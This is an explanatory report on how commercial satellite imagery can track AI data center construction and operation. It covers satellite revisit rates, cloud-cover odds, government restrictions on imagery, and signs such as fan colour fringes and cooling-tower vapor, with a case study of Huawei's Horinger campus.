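Planet's 3 m satellites look straight down, and as the Earth turns, each photographs a strip next to the one photographed by the satellite ahead of it. If a strip is 30 km wide and each satellite makes 15 daylight passes a day, about 90 satellites can cover the whole equator daily, so they don't need to aim at particular sites. Sources disagree on the size of Planet's fleet. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found 97 satellites of all types in the company's public orbit data, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) puts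 the number above 200.

Vantor can collect a little over 3.5 million square kilometers of imagery a day at 30 cm resolution. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land, so photographing all of it once would take about six weeks, even with no cloud and no repeats. Operators of 30 cm satellites therefore photograph what customers order, plus places whose images they expect to sell.

Orders in the same area also compete for the satellite's time. Pléiades Neo takes 12 seconds to turn by 30°, and in that time it passes over about 80 km of ground. It can photograph up to 13 targets in an area of 100 by 200 km on one pass. That is enough where there are few orders, but near a busy port or military base, the operator may skip a data center to fill a more valuable order.

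### The main optical systems

The table covers the main sub-meter systems as of late 2026. An asterisk marks an approximate figure based on operators' earlier announcements. Newer satellites may have changed these figures.

| System | Native GSD, looking straight down | Satellites | Claimed revisit | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView Legion (Vantor, US) | 34 cm | 6, plus 4 older Vantor satellites | Up to 15 times a day | All ten satellites and a favorable latitude; no angle given |
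| Pléiades Neo (Airbus, Europe) | 30 cm | 2 | Daily or twice daily | 30° or 46° off-nadir, any latitude, but four satellites |
| SkySat (Planet, US) | About 60 cm* | – | Several times a day* | Favorable latitudes |
| Pelican (Planet, US) | About 40 cm* | Growing; Pelican-11 launched in July 2026 | Up to 30 times a day* | The full planned fleet |
| BlackSky Gen-3 (US) | About 35 cm* | Growing; first launched in February 2025* | About hourly* | The full fleet, at middle latitudes |
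| Albedo (US) | 10 cm by design* | First launched in March 2025* | – | – |
| SuperView Neo-1 (China Siwei) | About 30 cm* | – | – | – |
| Jilin-1 (Chang Guang, China) | 50 cm to 1 m* | Over 100 | Every ten minutes | A future fleet; no angle given |

Legion's native GSD is 34 cm, although sellers describe its images as 30 cm. According to the image quality equation, the difference lowers an image's NIIRS rating by less than a fifth of a level.

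The size of Jilin-1 and its ten-minute goal come from The Economist's *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort* (2026), which also reports that SuperView Neo-1's images are as sharp as Vantor's. But Western analysts can't count on buying these images. Some researchers told the magazine that Chinese companies ignore them, and others are wary of the companies' possible military ties.

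Vantor has announced two more fleets, Pulse for 2027 and Vantage for 2029. Vantor (2026) describes Pulse as 40 cm-class and says the expanded fleet will be able to photograph a place as often as every 15 minutes.

### From chances to images

Satellite companies have not always met their plans for future fleets. In 2018 the American company BlackSky had one prototype in orbit and planned to have 20 satellites by 2020. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues reported in *Detection via Persistence* that this fleet would offer up to 30 chances a day to photograph a site, with 1 m resolution images for $400 or less. Launches were delayed, and BlackSky had only a handful of satellites at the end of 2020.

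Haddal and colleagues also ran one of the few published trials that compare images ordered with images received. They used seven other operators because BlackSky's fleet wasn't ready. Over two weeks in May 2018, they ordered 33 pictures of an industrial plant under construction and received 26. They call this an 83% success rate, though 26 out of 33 is 79%. They got about two images a day, including six within 25 hours, and the images took an average of 1.9 days to arrive.

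That is more than enough to follow the construction of a data center. But it took seven suppliers to get that many images, and the images differed in resolution, light and viewing angle. The paper doesn't report how many would have been good enough for counting equipment.

#### Competing orders

Governments are the operators' largest customers, and some buy capacity that nobody else can use. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces exclusive satellite time for German civil authorities. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in October 2001 the Pentagon bought all available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp images of the country. Apollo Mapping says Airbus reserves no Pléiades Neo capacity for governments. That should help private buyers, although a government can still place large orders as an ordinary customer.

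#### Price and delivery

The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. New images cost more than archived ones. Apollo Mapping's minimum archive order for Pléiades Neo is 25 square kilometers, which would cost about $375 at the bottom of that range. The cleared land at Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometers, so a buyer who wanted only the campus would pay for about seven times the area needed.

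Vantor advertises that it can deliver images 15 minutes after collection. For counting chillers, a delay of a day or two hardly matters, because the image still shows what was in the yard when the satellite took it.

#### Thin archives

An archive contains only images that somebody ordered or the operator chose to collect, and nobody can fill the gaps later. Archives have long records of cities, ports and military bases, but they may have few sharp images of a field outside a small town from before a developer announces a data center there.

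Coverage of data centers should improve as more customers take an interest in them. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises repeated images of construction sites to investors, builders and utilities, and shows a campus in Querétaro, Mexico, from 2022 to 2026. Images taken for those customers may later be available to others.

### When operators withhold images

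American operators need a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Until 2014, licenses barred them from selling images sharper than 50 cm to most customers. Limits on images of Israel were stricter. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, reports that NOAA eased those limits from 2 m to 0.4 m after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images.

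Licenses also allow "shutter control", under which the government can order a company to withhold images for national security. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a 2020 update requires any restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. The government has never formally used this power, but it has got similar results by asking companies to withhold images.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 6, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, a change it called its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On April 4 it began withholding the images indefinitely, including those taken since about March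 9. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. Vantor also restricted access, but told Columbia Journalism Review that it had received no explicit request.

Later reports conflict. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) described Planet restoring its Middle East images in July. On October 6, Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* said that no-go zones for high-resolution images, which had included some places in Europe and North America, had shrunk significantly. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a November New York Times report that restrictions had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026)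 reported that companies were still limiting access. Planet may have reopened part of its archive but kept withholding newer images, which could explain the conflict.

#### Data centers in the Gulf

The restrictions matter for AI because developers are building large data centers in the Gulf. The Federation of American Scientists used images from 2024 and 2025 to check Khazna's announcements about Ajman. Planet's hold covered the Gulf states, so an analyst repeating that check in April 2026 would have needed images from other operators or free Sentinel-2 images.

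Vantor's June 2026 page about monitoring data centers may also reflect the restrictions. Its image of the Mexican campus is from May 15, but its image of a site in Abu Dhabi is from January 30, four weeks before the war. Vantor may also have just preferred the older picture.

A two-week delay would have little effect on a record of construction, since the images keep their original dates. An indefinite hold leaves a gap in the record until the operator releases the images. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that two weeks was already enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting, and he doubted that a longer hold was justified.

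Journalists found ways around the hold. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post located 128 satellite images released by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution is enough to show a wrecked building but too coarse for counting chillers.

A government that relies on another country's commercial images to check an AI agreement could lose access to them in a dispute. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought and shared. The US government may soon have firmer control over what companies sell, because the House Intelligence Committee has passed a bill that would block operators from releasing "sensitive imagery", according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. Governments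 with their own satellites, or contracts with operators in several countries, would be less likely to lose access.

### Dating six weeks of work

Suppose a crew installs a row of chillers over six weeks, and an analyst wants to date the end of the work to within 30 days. Two images taken no more than 30 days apart are enough if the first shows an unfinished row and the second shows a complete one. Dating both the start and the end this closely takes at least three images, because the two dates are 42 days apart. If a usable image arrives exactly every 30 days, three images are enough 60% of the time, and four are always enough.

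In practice, usable images come at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random, an average of m days apart, the chance that the images on either side of the finish are no more than 30 days apart is

1 − (1 + 30/m) exp(−30/m)

| Average time between usable images | Usable images in six weeks | Chance of dating the finish to within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.4 | 26% |
| 15 days | 2.8 | 59% |
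| 10 days | 4.2 | 80% |
| 7.5 days | 5.6 | 91% |
| 5 days | 8.4 | 98% |

An analyst needs five or six usable images during the work to have about a 90% chance of dating its finish to within a month. An average of one a month isn't enough, because usable images arrive at random and many of the gaps between them are much longer than the average.

With a 30° limit, the two Pléiades Neo satellites get about 27 chances to photograph Abilene in six weeks. If the hall hides the chillers on half of those passes, clouds spoil half of the rest, and other customers' orders take half of what remains, the analyst gets about three images, or one every 12 or 13 days. That gives a 69% chance of dating the finish to within a month. A second fleet with the same number of chances would raise this to about 95%. The three losses are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them.

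Images of a half-finished row can narrow the dates further. If one image shows 6 of 30 chillers in place and another three weeks later shows 21, the crew installed about five a week. At that pace, it started about eight days before the earlier image and will finish about 13 days after the later one. A late delivery or a second crew would make these estimates wrong.

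## How much do clouds get in the way?

Cloud covers about 55% of the world's land at any one time, so it is normal for a satellite to lose half of its passes to cloud. This varies widely by location. A site in the United Arab Emirates is visible on most days, while one in southern Malaysia may be visible on only one day in five.

*Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS Onboard the Terra* (King, Platnick and colleagues, 2013) is the source of the 55% figure, which is based on 12 years of data from MODIS, a type of camera on two NASA satellites. One satellite passes over at about 10:30 a.m. and the other at about 1:30 p.m., and land was up to 20% cloudier on the later pass. According to *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability for operational Earth observation* (Sudmanns, Tiede and colleagues, 2019), Sentinel-2's orbit is timed for 10:30 a.m.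 partly to avoid cloud. WorldView Legion's inclined orbits give it extra chances to take images, but some of these come in the cloudier afternoon.

Clouds block more of the view when a satellite looks at an angle. King and colleagues cite evidence that MODIS detects noticeably more cloud at a slant than straight down, partly because a slanted line of sight passes through more of any thin cloud. Tall clouds also hide the ground behind them, as buildings do. At 30° off-nadir, a cloud 1 km thick hides an extra 660 m of ground.

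Wilson and Jetz (2016), in *Remotely Sensed High-Resolution Global Cloud Dynamics for Predicting Ecosystem and Biodiversity Distributions*, mapped how often MODIS flagged each 1 km-wide square as cloudy. The median frequency was 51%, but the frequency was 80% or more in equatorial South America, the Congo basin and Southeast Asia. Their monthly figures were typically within about 8 percentage points of weather-station records.

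Cloud cover varies more by season in some places than in others. In the monsoon regions of India, its monthly averages have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so an analyst can wait for the dry season. In tropical rainforest regions the standard deviation is about 6 points, and no season is distinctly less cloudy. Cloud cover in the same month also differs from year to year, typically by about 11 points.

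### One percentage for a whole scene

Image catalogs list a cloud percentage for each scene, and buyers often use it to filter out cloudy images, but it can be a poor guide to whether a single campus is visible. Sudmanns and colleagues explain that each Sentinel-2 tile, 100 km on a side, has a single percentage. They count a tile as cloud-free if cloud covers no more than 10% of it, so a "cloud-free" tile can contain up to 1,000 square kilometers of cloud, nearly 300 times the area of the cleared land at Abilene.

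A buyer who rejects every tile that is more than 10% cloudy will miss some usable images. If clouds are scattered at random over a tile that is 80% cloudy, any one yard still has a 20% chance of being clear of cloud.

Smaller scenes have the same problem. UP42, an online marketplace for satellite images, sells new SkySat and Pelican images that cover 5 by 5 km and may have up to 15% cloud, a limit the buyer can't change. That allows 3.75 square km of cloud, enough to cover the entire 3.5-square-km Abilene site. Planet (2021) promised SkySat customers repeated attempts until an image met the cloud requirement or the program ended, but an image could meet such a requirement with every chiller under cloud.

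A map of where the clouds are in an image is more useful than the percentage of the image they cover. *Assessment of Sentinel-2 spatial and temporal coverage based on the scene classification* (2024) uses a map that comes with processed Sentinel-2 images. Software makes the map by labeling each pixel with what it probably shows. An analyst can check the labels over the yard or look at the preview image. Two partly cloudy images may also be enough for a count if one shows the east yard, the other shows the west, and little changed between them.

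### The odds in eight data-center regions

Let p be the chance that one attempt gives a clear view of the site. If attempts are independent, a clear view takes 1/p attempts on average, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten attempts all fail about 3% of the time when p is 0.3, and about 35% when p is 0.1.

NOAA's *Comparative Climatic Data For the United States Through 2015* provides data for estimating p at American sites. Weather observers classed each day as clear (average daytime cloud cover of up to three tenths), partly cloudy (four to seven tenths) or cloudy (eight tenths or more). Washington Dulles airport, beside the large cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, averaged 92 clear days a year, 105 partly cloudy and 168 cloudy. If a given patch of ground is unobscured by clouds 85% of the time on clear days, 45% on partly cloudy days and 10% on cloudy days,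 p is 0.39.

The table applies the same weights to other stations. Figures marked "rough" are estimates from a region's general climate and could each be off by 0.1 or more.

| Region | p | Mean wait (attempts) | Ten attempts all fail | Attempts for a 90% chance of success | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia | 0.2 | 5 | 11% | 11 | Wilson and Jetz, for Southeast Asia |
| Guizhou, China | 0.2 | 5 | 11% | 11 | Rough |
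| Ireland | 0.25 | 4 | 6% | 8 | Rough |
| Northern Virginia | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 5 | NOAA, for Dulles |
| Memphis | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.3% | 4 | NOAA, for Little Rock and Tupelo |
| Abilene | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 4 | Rough |
| Inner Mongolia | 0.55 | 1.8 | Under 0.1% | 3 | Rough |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.7 | 1.4 | Under 0.1% | 2 | Rough |

The Memphis estimate is fairly reliable because the city lies between Little Rock, Arkansas, and Tupelo, Mississippi, which have almost identical records. The Abilene figure is consistent with the 0.48 for Dodge City, Kansas, which is about 600 km north on the same dry side of the plains. The figure for the desert city of Yuma, Arizona, is 0.67, close to the estimate for the Emirates.

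An annual average can be misleading for a job that lasts six weeks. At Dulles, p ranges from about 0.35 in January to 0.46 in October. The swing is larger at South Bend, Indiana, near one of Amazon's biggest AI campuses, where p is about 0.24 in December and 0.45 in August. An analyst gets about half as many clear views of a chiller installation there in winter as in summer.

NOAA's cloud records are also old: automatic sensors began replacing human observers in the 1990s, and the agency stopped updating the figures. The records cover all daylight hours, including the cloudier afternoons, so they may slightly understate the odds of a clear sky at 10:30 a.m.

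### Cloudy days come in runs

The formulas above assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Satellite planners often make the same assumption. *Simulated annealing based heuristic for multiple agile satellites scheduling under cloud coverage* (2020) treats each pass as either completely blocked or completely clear, at random. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Satellite Scheduling Under Cloud Cover Uncertainty* (2024) gives each pass its own probability of success but still multiplies the probabilities of failure together.

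Real weather lasts. A storm system or a layer of low cloud can sit over a site for days, so a cloudy day makes another cloudy day more likely. Astronomers have the same difficulty. *Prospects of long-time-series observations from Dome C for transit search* (2008), about a possible telescope site in Antarctica, uses a model in which clear and cloudy spells alternate. If the sky is clear a fraction p of the time and clear spells last T days on average, cloudy spells must last

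T(1 − p)/p

days on average. With p = 0.3 and clear spells of two days, cloudy spells average 4.7 days.

The table assumes that a satellite tries to take an image once a day and that each day of a cloudy spell is equally likely to be the last. It compares the result with what we would expect if the attempts were independent, again using clear spells of two days.

| | p = 0.3, independent | p = 0.3, in spells | p = 0.1, independent | p = 0.1, in spells |
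|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 3.3 days | 4.3 days | 10 days | 17 days |
| Ten daily attempts all fail | 3% | 8% | 35% | 54% |

When clear days cluster, their average number stays the same, but an analyst often gets three good images in one week and none for the next three weeks. Attempts several days apart are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them.

#### Several passes on one day

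Clustering is even stronger within a day. Suppose 20% of days are clear throughout, 60% are overcast throughout, and the other 20% have broken cloud, which gives each pass a 50% chance of a clear view. Across all days, a single pass then has a 30% chance.

| Passes | Chance of a clear view if passes were independent | Chance when all are on one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 35% |
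| 15 | 99.5% | 40% |

Vantor's claimed 15 chances a day to image a site are not 15 independent chances of clear sky. Fifteen passes on one day are less likely to give a clear view than two passes on days with unrelated weather, which would give the full 51% chance. Extra passes on the same day do help under broken cloud and at sites where morning fog usually lifts by noon. They can also show both sides of a hall while the sky is clear.

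Sudmanns and colleagues examined Sentinel-2's worldwide record for 2017 and found that places the satellites photographed more often did not necessarily get more cloud-free scenes. Europe, for example, was among the most frequently photographed regions, but much of it is cloudy.

### How often PlanetScope gets through

*A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope high spatial resolution* (Roy, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest published count of images from a daily fleet. It covers all 175.8 million PlanetScope images that Planet made available from December 2019 through November 2020, when between 100 and 133 satellites were working each month. The average time between images was calculated for each of 4.7 million points on land, spaced 5.6 km apart, and the median was 30.3 hours. About 9% of the points had no images, mostly in the interior of Greenland and Antarctica.

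The 30.3 hours is the time between released images, whether or not the ground is visible in them. That works out to about 289 images a year. If 45% of them show a given site, the analyst gets about 130 clear views a year, or one every 2.8 days. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the count already excludes the cloudiest images. Planet doesn't release an image if clouds prevent its software from working out the exact location.

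At a site in the wet tropics with p = 0.2, the same calculation gives 58 clear views a year, or one every 6.3 days on average. Sentinel-2 passes about every five days, so the average wait for a clear view is 25 days, and cloud, shadow and haze can obscure a tropical site on every pass for several months. This makes a daily fleet worth paying for in Johor, even if Sentinel-2's free images are enough in Abilene.

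Low winter sun further reduces the number of images in the north. Planet only photographs land where the sun is more than 10° above the horizon. Roy and colleagues found that PlanetScope satellites most often passed at 10:03, 10:16 or 10:29 a.m., depending on their generation. In late December, the sun over Dublin is about 9° high at 10:03 and 11° at 10:30, so some of the fleet would have skipped Dublin around the solstice, in one of the cloudiest parts of the year. In Oslo, farther north, the sun is then too low at all three times.

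### Images that are only partly spoiled

Clouds only partly obscure many images. *Global Overview of Usable Landsat and Sentinel-2 Data for 1982–2023* (Lewińska, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) records day by day whether satellites had a usable view of 475,150 points on land. It excludes any pixel that contains cloud, thin high cloud, cloud shadow or snow, or that lies within 40 m of a cloud or its shadow. These rules are meant for studying plants, where a small error in color matters. An analyst who only needs to count boxes in a yard can use some of the images these rules exclude.

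#### Thin cloud and haze

Optical thickness measures how much light a layer of air or cloud removes from a straight path. A layer of thickness t lets a fraction exp(−t) of the light straight through. According to King and colleagues, MODIS reliably detects clouds with an optical thickness of 0.4 or more, so a day it records as clear can still include cloud that scatters up to a third of the light coming from the ground. The scattered light adds a pale haze to the image.

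The image quality equation gives a rough estimate of how much thin cloud degrades an image. If the signal-to-noise ratio starts at the average of 10.6 and the signal falls by the share of light lost, an optical thickness of 0.4 lowers the ratio to 7.1 and the NIIRS rating by about 0.2. An optical thickness of 1 lowers the ratio to 3.9, slightly below the range to which the equation was fitted. The rating then drops by about 0.6, nearly as much as it would from going from 30 cm to 50 cm pixels. Both losses are minimums because the cloud also adds noise.

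Analysts can usually still count whole chillers through thin cloud, but the fans are harder to see. Increasing the contrast can help if the cloud is even. It helps less with wispy cloud, which could cover one end of a row and lead an analyst to mistake the machines there for a different type.

#### Smoke and dust

Smoke particles are small and scatter blue light much more than near-infrared light, so an analyst can see through moderate smoke better in the near-infrared band. WorldView-3 records that band with pixels no smaller than 1.24 m. Chillers at Trane's closest recommended spacing repeat every 4.35 m, or 3.5 pixels, so an analyst might be able to count whole machines but not their fans.

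Desert dust has larger particles, which scatter all these colors more evenly, so switching bands helps less. This matters in the Emirates, where dust and humid haze probably spoil more images for detailed work than one would expect from the cloud figures.

#### Cloud shadow

A cloud's shadow falls well away from the cloud. Lewińska and colleagues assume a cloud height of 2,000 m when they search for shadows. With the sun 30° above the horizon, a cloud at that height casts its shadow 3.5 km away. A campus at the center of a scene 5 km wide is only 2.5 km from the nearest edge, so a cloud outside the image can shade the whole campus while the catalog correctly lists 0% cloud.

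Machines in a cloud's shadow remain visible, as they do in a building's shadow, but the image is noisier. They also cast no sharp shadows, so an analyst loses the dark gaps between pale chillers and the shadow lengths that help identify generators.

#### Snow

Twenty centimeters of snow doesn't hide a chiller 2.67 m tall. Its dark sides and long winter shadow may stand out better against white ground. But snow can cover the fan openings on a machine that isn't running, and it completely hides low or flat things, including empty pads, new slabs and refilled trenches. An analyst could therefore count the machines already in place but not the remaining empty pads.

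Software can also mistake snow for cloud, which causes errors in catalogs. Wilson and Jetz found that their map overstates cloud above 60° latitude and suggested snow detection as a possible reason. Sudmanns and colleagues found that Sentinel-2's cloud percentages were consistently wrong in high places with little vegetation. If similar errors affect the dry, snowy plateau of Inner Mongolia, filtering for images with little cloud could exclude good winter images of its data centers.

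### The time between usable images

The usable-image interval is the average time between images good enough for the task. It equals the time between chances divided by the share of chances left after all the losses. The table extends the earlier Pléiades Neo calculation for Abilene to two more sites. It keeps the 30° angle limit and the guesses that the hall and competing orders each halve the chances, and adds a guess that haze, shadow or snow spoils a fifth of those left.

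| Average interval after each loss | Ajman, UAE (p = 0.7) | Abilene (p = 0.5) | Johor (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances within 30° | 1.7 days | 1.6 days | 1.9 days |
| Yard not hidden by the hall | 3.4 days | 3.2 days | 3.8 days |
| No cloud over the site | 4.9 days | 6.4 days | 19 days |
| Order not displaced by another | 9.7 days | 13 days | 38 days |
| No serious haze, shadow or snow | 12 days | 16 days | 48 days |
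| Chance of dating the end of an installation to within 30 days | 71% | 56% | 13% |

The satellites pass over the three sites almost equally often, but a usable image takes four times as long to get in Johor as in Ajman. A six-week installation in Johor could easily start and finish without a single usable image. Because cloudy days cluster, this is more likely than the average suggests, and the percentages in the last row are probably a little high.

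The cloud figures are estimates too, and the losses are not fully independent. An operator with a good weather forecast can skip a cloudy site and photograph it on a better day, which would shorten the waits. Tightening the angle limit to 20° would reduce the chances to photograph Johor from one every 1.9 days to one every 3 days, and would lengthen the final interval to about 75 days if nothing else changed.

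Buyers can shorten the interval between clear images of a cloudy site most by using additional satellites that pass over on different days. They can use radar to cover the remaining gaps.

Free images involve fewer losses because nobody has to order them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) describes software that looks for the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of a data center within a 30-day window. The satellites make about six passes in that time. With p = 0.4, all six fail about 5% of the time if the passes are independent, so the window suits most of the eastern United States. In Johor, all six would fail 26% of the time, and two months would be safer.

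Image records can have long gaps even where the sky is mostly clear. The Federation of American Scientists followed the Ajman data center with six sharp Google Earth images from May 2024 to August 2025. The gaps between them range from 13 to 197 days and average 95. The Federation may have left out images that showed nothing new, but the sky was mostly clear, so gaps of several months suggest too few archived images more than bad weather. Paying for new images could probably have filled most of those gaps, but it would have helped less in cloudier Johor.

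## Can an image show whether the equipment is running?

A clear image of a yard shows which machines the owner has installed. An analyst can count them to estimate how much heat the site could release at full load, but not how much it was releasing on the day of the image. A finished hall may also be unused while crews install the computers.

Some images show signs that a building is in use, mainly colored fringes on cooling fans, water vapor above cooling towers, cars parked at the entrances, and the end of construction work. Fringes are the most direct sign because the fans' movement causes them. Cars are weaker evidence because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they show only that staff are probably on site. The Federation considers satellite images better for tracking construction than what happens afterward.

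### Colored fringes

Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, and software then overlays the images. Anything that moved in the meantime appears as separate colored copies. Keto and Watters (2023), in *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images*, call these copies "ghosts" and find that people can easily spot them on cars, boats and aircraft. They cite a delay of 0.2 seconds between the black-and-white and color images from the QuickBird satellite.

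Van Etten (2024), in *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery*, used the delay between color bands to find moving vehicles. The delay is about 0.56 seconds for Planet's 50 cm SkySat images and 0.8 seconds for its 3 m images, by his estimate. A car traveling at 15 m/s covers 12 m in 0.8 seconds, or four 3 m pixels. In the SkySat images, his software reached an F1 score of 0.81 for moving cars but only 0.39 for parked ones. In the 3 m images, it couldn't find parked cars at all, and it scored 0.28 for moving cars and 0.49 for moving trucks and buses.

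Only the blades of a running fan move. If a pale blade is over one part of the dark opening when the red band is recorded and over another part when the blue band is recorded, the image shows a reddish patch and a bluish one.

The strength of the fringe depends on the fan's speed. A fan with six blades looks the same after every sixth of a turn. If the bands are recorded 0.2 seconds apart and the fan makes 125 turns a minute, it advances two and a half blade spacings between them. Each blade then lands midway between two earlier positions, which gives the strongest fringe. At 150 turns a minute the fan advances exactly three spacings, so every blade lands where another one was and the fringe disappears. A third band, recorded at a different moment, makes this coincidence less likely.

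For the same reason, a fringe doesn't show how fast a fan is turning. In the example, fans turning 75, 125 or 175 times a minute would all look the same.

#### Which fans are large enough?

Whether color fringes are visible depends on the size of the coarser color pixels, which are at least 1.24 m wide on WorldView-3. A 5.5 m cooling-tower fan, like those in Omaha, is 4.4 color pixels across, so it can show colored blotches but probably not separate blades. A 0.95 m chiller fan is smaller than one color pixel, so its reds and blues mostly blend into gray.

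If three color pixels are a realistic minimum, the fan has to be at least about 3.7 m across. A 30 cm image sharp enough to count the fans on Abilene's chillers may therefore not show whether they are turning. PlanetScope's 3.7 m pixels are too coarse even for the fans in Omaha.

These limits are estimates from pixel sizes. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares fringes with fans known to be running or idle.

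#### False fringes and test runs

Moving clouds also produce fringes, as Van Etten found, and poorly aligned color bands produce them along every sharp edge. An analyst can check for both by looking at objects that don't move. If the roof edges and some of the fans have no fringes, fringes on the other fans probably come from their motion.

However, moving fans don't prove that the computers are working. Wind can turn an idle fan, and crews test cooling equipment before a building opens. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a few of Building 1's fans have color artifacts, but Epoch AI counts no IT power at the site. Construction equipment and unfinished ground remained around the neighboring building. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes such artifacts on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational.

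### Seven images of Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists seven high-resolution images and uses signs like these to date when three of the buildings started operating. Buildings 1 to 3 are in the West Zone and Buildings 4 to 6 in the South Zone.

| Date | What Epoch AI saw | Buildings counted as operational | IT power counted |
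|---|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers; shells of 2 and 5 under construction | None | 0 MW |
| June 8, 2025 | Paving and landscaping mostly done around Building 4; Building 5 still without cooling or generators | None | 0 MW |
| June 11, 2025 | Fringes on some of Building 1's tower fans | 1 | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above some of Building 1's towers; new towers on Building 4, but no vapor and a crane overhead | 1 | 42 MW |
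| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fringes on some tower fans and cars in front; Building 5 almost complete | 1 and 4 | 87 MW |
| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 complete, with construction equipment around it | 1 and 4 | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fringes on some tower fans | 1, 4 and 5 | 170 MW |

The seven dates probably correspond to the seven images, although Epoch AI gives the latest image's date as August 20 in one place.

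Epoch AI checked more than the fringes. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains that they treated vapor or moving fans as evidence of operation only if the building already looked finished from outside, including its cooling, generators and parking, with no construction under way.

There is fairly good evidence that the three buildings were in use by August, but their start dates are uncertain. Epoch AI dates each start to the first image that showed signs of operation, and the building may have been running for weeks by then. The South Zone has no entry between May 12 and August 18, a gap of 98 days. If Building 5 was equally likely to start on any day in that gap, its recorded date is 49 days late on average. Building 5 accounts for 83 of the 170 MW, so the total for early August could be too low by almost half.

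Building 4 has a similar gap of 68 days before May 12, but its start is harder to define because Epoch AI concluded on March 5 only that it wasn't running at full capacity. Some of its computers may already have been in use. Neither zone has an entry for the almost nine months before March 5. Building 1 looked complete in February 2025 and may have started at any time before June 11, even before the February image.

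The sky over Inner Mongolia is clear roughly half the time, so these gaps are probably due more to how few images anyone took or bought than to cloud. A start date could also be too early if the fans were turning only for a test.

Building 2 has shown no sign of operation. A local government's announcement that the building had passed a completion step is more useful than the images for estimating when it will start. Epoch AI allows three months after the announcement for installing the servers, and estimates that the building will start operating on December 22, 2026.

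### Why a missing sign proves little

The air leaving a cooling tower is warm and nearly saturated with water vapor. It forms a visible plume only if it mixes with air cold enough to make the vapor condense. If saturated air at 25 °C mixes with an equal amount of half-saturated air at 0 °C, the mixture contains about 12.7 grams of water per cubic meter but can hold only 11, so some of it condenses into fog. On a dry summer day at 35 °C, the same tower would release air at 30 °C without forming fog.

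The Horinger dates fit this pattern. Epoch AI recorded vapor in early March, when the air there is usually cold, and only fringes in May, June and August. The lack of vapor above Building 4 in March is better evidence than it would have been in summer, because Building 1's towers were producing vapor that day.

Cold weather doesn't guarantee vapor either. According to Huawei's *FusionCol8000-E Indirect Evaporative Cooling Solution*, the FusionCol8000-E runs its fans but not its water pumps at 16 °C or below, so it would produce no plume in cold weather, when plumes are easiest to see. Horinger's towers are different equipment, but other evaporative systems can also run without evaporating water. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers reject heat without releasing water vapor, so looking for vapor doesn't help at a site like Abilene.

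The share of cooling fans that are turning is a poor measure of a data center's load. A Huawei reference design for AI data centers pairs each working cooling tower and chiller with a spare, so half of the towers could be idle at full load. An owner might instead run every fan slowly to save power. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power.

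Suppose fringes appear in 60% of images of running buildings and 5% of images of idle ones. For an analyst who starts with even odds, seeing fringes raises the chance that the building is running to 92%, while seeing none lowers it only to 30%. The 60% and 5% rates are guesses, but with any similar rates, the absence of fringes would be weak evidence that the building is idle.

A data center may be running even with a crane on site, since owners can keep building or upgrading after the first computers start. The end of construction doesn't prove that a building is running, either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* counts Building 3 as operational because little construction work remained, though there was no direct sign that it was running. That is a reasonable guess if the company had chips waiting, but it could be months too early if the chips or the power arrived late.

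### Heat seen from orbit

All surfaces give off infrared light, and warmer ones give off more. A thermal camera might therefore show that a chiller is working even if its fans are too small to produce fringes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing this with HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026. Commercial operations began on June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

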